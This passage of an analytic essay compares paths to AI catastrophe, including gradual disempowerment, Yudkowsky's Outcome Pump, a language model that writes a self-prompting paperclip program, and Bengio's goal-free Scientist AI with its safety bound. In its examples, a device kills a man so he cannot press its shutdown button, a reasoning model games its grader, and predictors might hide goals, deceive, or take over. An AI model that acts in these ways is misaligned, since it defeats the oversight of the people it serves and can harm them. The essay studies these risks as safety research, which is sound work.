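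Gradual disempowerment might count as an existential catastrophe even if people stayed rich, because humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future. Many people would think this much less bad than extinction. A reader can accept that gradual disempowerment is likely and still doubt that it would be as bad as the takeovers in other catastrophe arguments.

### Whether anyone would resist

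Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, in which people who lose influence then lose more of it. In real societies, a loss of influence also produces strikes, new parties and new laws. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

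Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and states to fear falling behind rivals that automate faster. But Jedlička is right that timing matters, because gradual disempowerment requires people to lose their leverage before enough of them decide to use it. Workers have the most leverage before AI replaces them, so a strong reaction to the first large job losses could change what happens later.

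Resistance wouldn't necessarily be peaceful either. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. A violent conflict over automation would be another catastrophe that doesn't require AI to have goals, and it might not even require AI to be as capable as people feared.

*Gradual Disempowerment* implicitly assumes that AI systems will act with little supervision, since firms can't replace managers with software that only gives advice. These systems would be agents in the behavioural sense while at work. But people would still lose influence even if each system followed its instructions perfectly and had no goals beyond its task. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not the work of any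 single agent. It suggests that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, states come to optimize for their own survival and power. States that protect themselves tend to last longer than states that don't, and human officials have usually limited how far they go. So the argument doesn't require goal-directed AI, but it does require competition to favour institutions that behave as if they had goals.

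### A dangerous plan from a system without goals

The most difficult case is a system that has no goals but returns a plan that would be disastrous to carry out. Bostrom warned that a tool with a powerful enough search might find a solution its users never intended. *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group post about his book, discusses how a search differs from a goal. In the discussion, one reader takes Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, so a tool would be dangerous in the same way as an agent.

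Yudkowsky had already illustrated this idea in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with the "Outcome Pump", a device that has no mind and resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A man tries to save his mother from a burning building by setting the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The pump's danger depends on how strongly it selects. Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter has a one-in-ten chance of carrying her out and the gas main has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding. The explosion would move her further, so the pump favours it.

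| How strongly the pump favours the explosion | Relative weight of explosion | Relative weight of rescue | More likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.0001 | 0.1 | Rescue, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 10 million times | 10 | 0.1 | Explosion, by 100 to 1 |

The man makes the same request in both rows. Weak selection mostly picks between outcomes that were already likely, while strong selection finds one that nobody would have thought to rule out.

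The pump even does something similar to resisting shutdown. It has a button for users to press if they regret their wish, and its settings give a very low score to any future in which someone presses it, which is supposed to stop the pump from upsetting people. When the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. This future scores well because he dies before he can press the button, although the pump has no wish to survive.

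The pump is still an agent by the behavioural definition while a wish is in force, because it steers events toward a target whatever stands in the way and without anyone's help. It isn't an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it has no plans and no model of the world.

Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the example isn't about AI. He had meant it to show how complicated human values are, and he denied having claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand them. His denial matters for the comparison because an AI system that predicts people's objections could discard the exploding building at once. Drexler suggests building such predictions into planning systems, so that they drop options people would clearly hate and report the risks of the others.

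### When someone carries out the plan

A system that prints a plan and stops is less of an agent than the pump, because somebody else has to act. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about such a system, a language model that has no memory or wants and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

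The user in the story doesn't run the program. If he had, it might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. In the worst version, copies of the model running inside the program improve it until it becomes a powerful system devoted to making paperclips. The model suggested the program because it seemed a good answer to the question, not because the model had a goal of creating such a system.

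This worst version would be hard for a model that can only think for ten seconds, and the post acknowledges that the program might fail. The smaller claim is much easier to accept, since a system doesn't have to be an agent to write one. The story's main safeguard is a user who looks at the program and decides not to run it. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because by 2026 people regularly let coding agents run commands that nobody had read.

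*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* concludes that the danger comes from optimization and that agents are only its most effective means. A commenter objected that agency and optimization power can't be independent under any reasonable definitions. The objection has some force, because a system that finds excellent plans must be able to predict what different actions would lead to, which is a large part of agentic planning. The rest is having an aim and acting on the plan, and here the user supplies both.

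Agency is still involved, but the user and the search together do what an agent does. The argument no longer assumes that the AI keeps a goal of its own between requests. Even without that assumption, a plan can include everything that instrumental convergence predicts. If someone asks for as many paperclips as possible, the best plan may be to seek power, even if the planner doesn't care whether anyone follows it.

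People have better defences against a planner with no goals of its own than against an agent with bad goals. Such a planner has no reason to hide a flaw in its plan, provided its developers train it in the right way. Drexler distinguishes between scoring advice by its actual results and scoring it by the results it would have if someone followed it. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise. The client has a 20% chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after a misleading one. Scored by actual results, the honest advice is worth 20 on average and the misleading advice 90, so training would favour deception. Scored by the results if the client follows the plan, both are worth 100, so training would not favour deception.

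Drexler accepts that this doesn't make the plan safe. It removes the incentive to disguise a terrible plan, but a reader can still miss the problem, as with Yudkowsky's DNA sequence. Competition might also restore the incentive, since companies that sell advice make more money when customers like it. The capability-only argument from dangerous plans is therefore sound, but it depends on people making an open-ended request, getting a plan too complicated to check, and carrying it out anyway. The plan would also have to do enormous damage before anyone could stop it to cause a catastrophe.

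### Takeover and the Scientist AI

A takeover by a misaligned AI does not follow from capability alone, because the AI itself must have a goal that conflicts with human interests and keep pursuing it when people object. Each of Carlsmith's premises concerns systems that plan, and his conclusion does not follow without that condition.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes making AI much safer, and preventing a takeover, by removing goal-directedness while keeping intelligence. It argues that a dangerous agent combines intelligence, means of acting on the world and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of them reduces the danger. An intelligent system that could act on the world but had no goals would have nothing to gain from keeping control from people.

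The proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that develops theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Scientist AI would estimate the likely consequences, but would have no goal that depended on whether the patch was installed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the idea as an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

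In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gave a mathematical safety argument for the plan. The paper concentrates on the part that makes predictions and proposes two ways to keep it from acquiring goals. One is to label its training data carefully. If a company says its product is safe, the label records that the company said so, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim is true. The predictor can then learn why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

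The other they call consequence-invariant training. Developers score each prediction against a fixed set of data and never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answer. The reward-seeking version of o3 had learned to choose whatever its grader would approve of, but this predictor would get no such signal, so training would not favor an election forecast for helping to make itself come true.

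Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main result limits how likely that is:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

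Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the predictor to understate the danger in many separate answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

This reasoning resembles the counting argument for deceptive AI, which held that most possible goals are bad, so training would probably produce a bad one. The 2026 argument reaches the opposite conclusion because very few possible predictors are dangerous, so training will probably miss them. Belrose and Pope's objection to the counting argument, that training doesn't choose at random, applies here too. The factor C allows for this, which makes the 2026 argument more careful than a simple count. But the result is reassuring only to the extent that the evidence shows C is small. If C were 100 million in the example, the limit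 on the risk would rise to one in ten.

The predictor might also develop a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues would require it to state the claims behind a prediction in ordinary language and give each one a probability, so that a false explanation would tend to clash with its other answers. They admit that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, but they think a hidden planner would still need to make many coordinated errors to cause a catastrophe, which brings the argument back to R and C.

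*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that the proposed method won't work and that a successful Scientist AI would lead to the same alignment failures as an agent. The paperclip story helps illustrate the second objection. Someone could ask an honest predictor which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do this automatically. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would be a very capable agent.

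The proposal's supporters don't deny this. Bengio and colleagues put any necessary agency in separate code that people can inspect, and have the predictor block actions that look too dangerous. That is an improvement on a goal hidden inside a neural network. But their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the agents people build on top of the predictor. It also assumes that the data contain enough information for a good predictor to recognise danger, so the predictor won't block a new kind of poison if nothing in the data suggests that it is poisonous.

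By late 2026, the Scientist AI was still mainly a research programme. The July paper states what data labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions and says the group is now working on extensions that act as agents. Customers want AI that does things, so there are good practical reasons for these extensions, but they mean that even the best-known project to separate intelligence from agency expects to add some agency back.

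If the project succeeds, it will make a takeover less likely but do little about several of the other dangers. A dictator could use honest predictions to find opponents, after removing the guardrail. A company could use them to replace its managers. The catastrophes differ mainly in what they need besides capability:

| Catastrophe | What it needs besides capability | Does the AI need goals of its own? |
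|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People who want to do enormous harm, access to the AI, and defences that fail | No |
| Concentration of power | A small group that controls obedient AI before its rivals can match it, and no longer needs other people's cooperation | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that stop depending on people, competition that rewards them for it, and too little resistance | No, though the AI must act with little supervision |
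| Disruptive or seductive services | Sellers who profit and customers who accept the harm, plus some way for the damage to become catastrophic | No |
| A dangerous plan | An open-ended request, a powerful search, and someone who carries out the plan without seeing the flaw | No, because the user supplies the aim |
| An accidental agent made of services | Connections between services that produce lasting, goal-like behaviour nobody intended | No single service does, but the group must behave as if it had them |
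| Takeover by misaligned AI | Means of acting on the world, and a good enough chance of success | Yes, and they must make power over people worth seeking |
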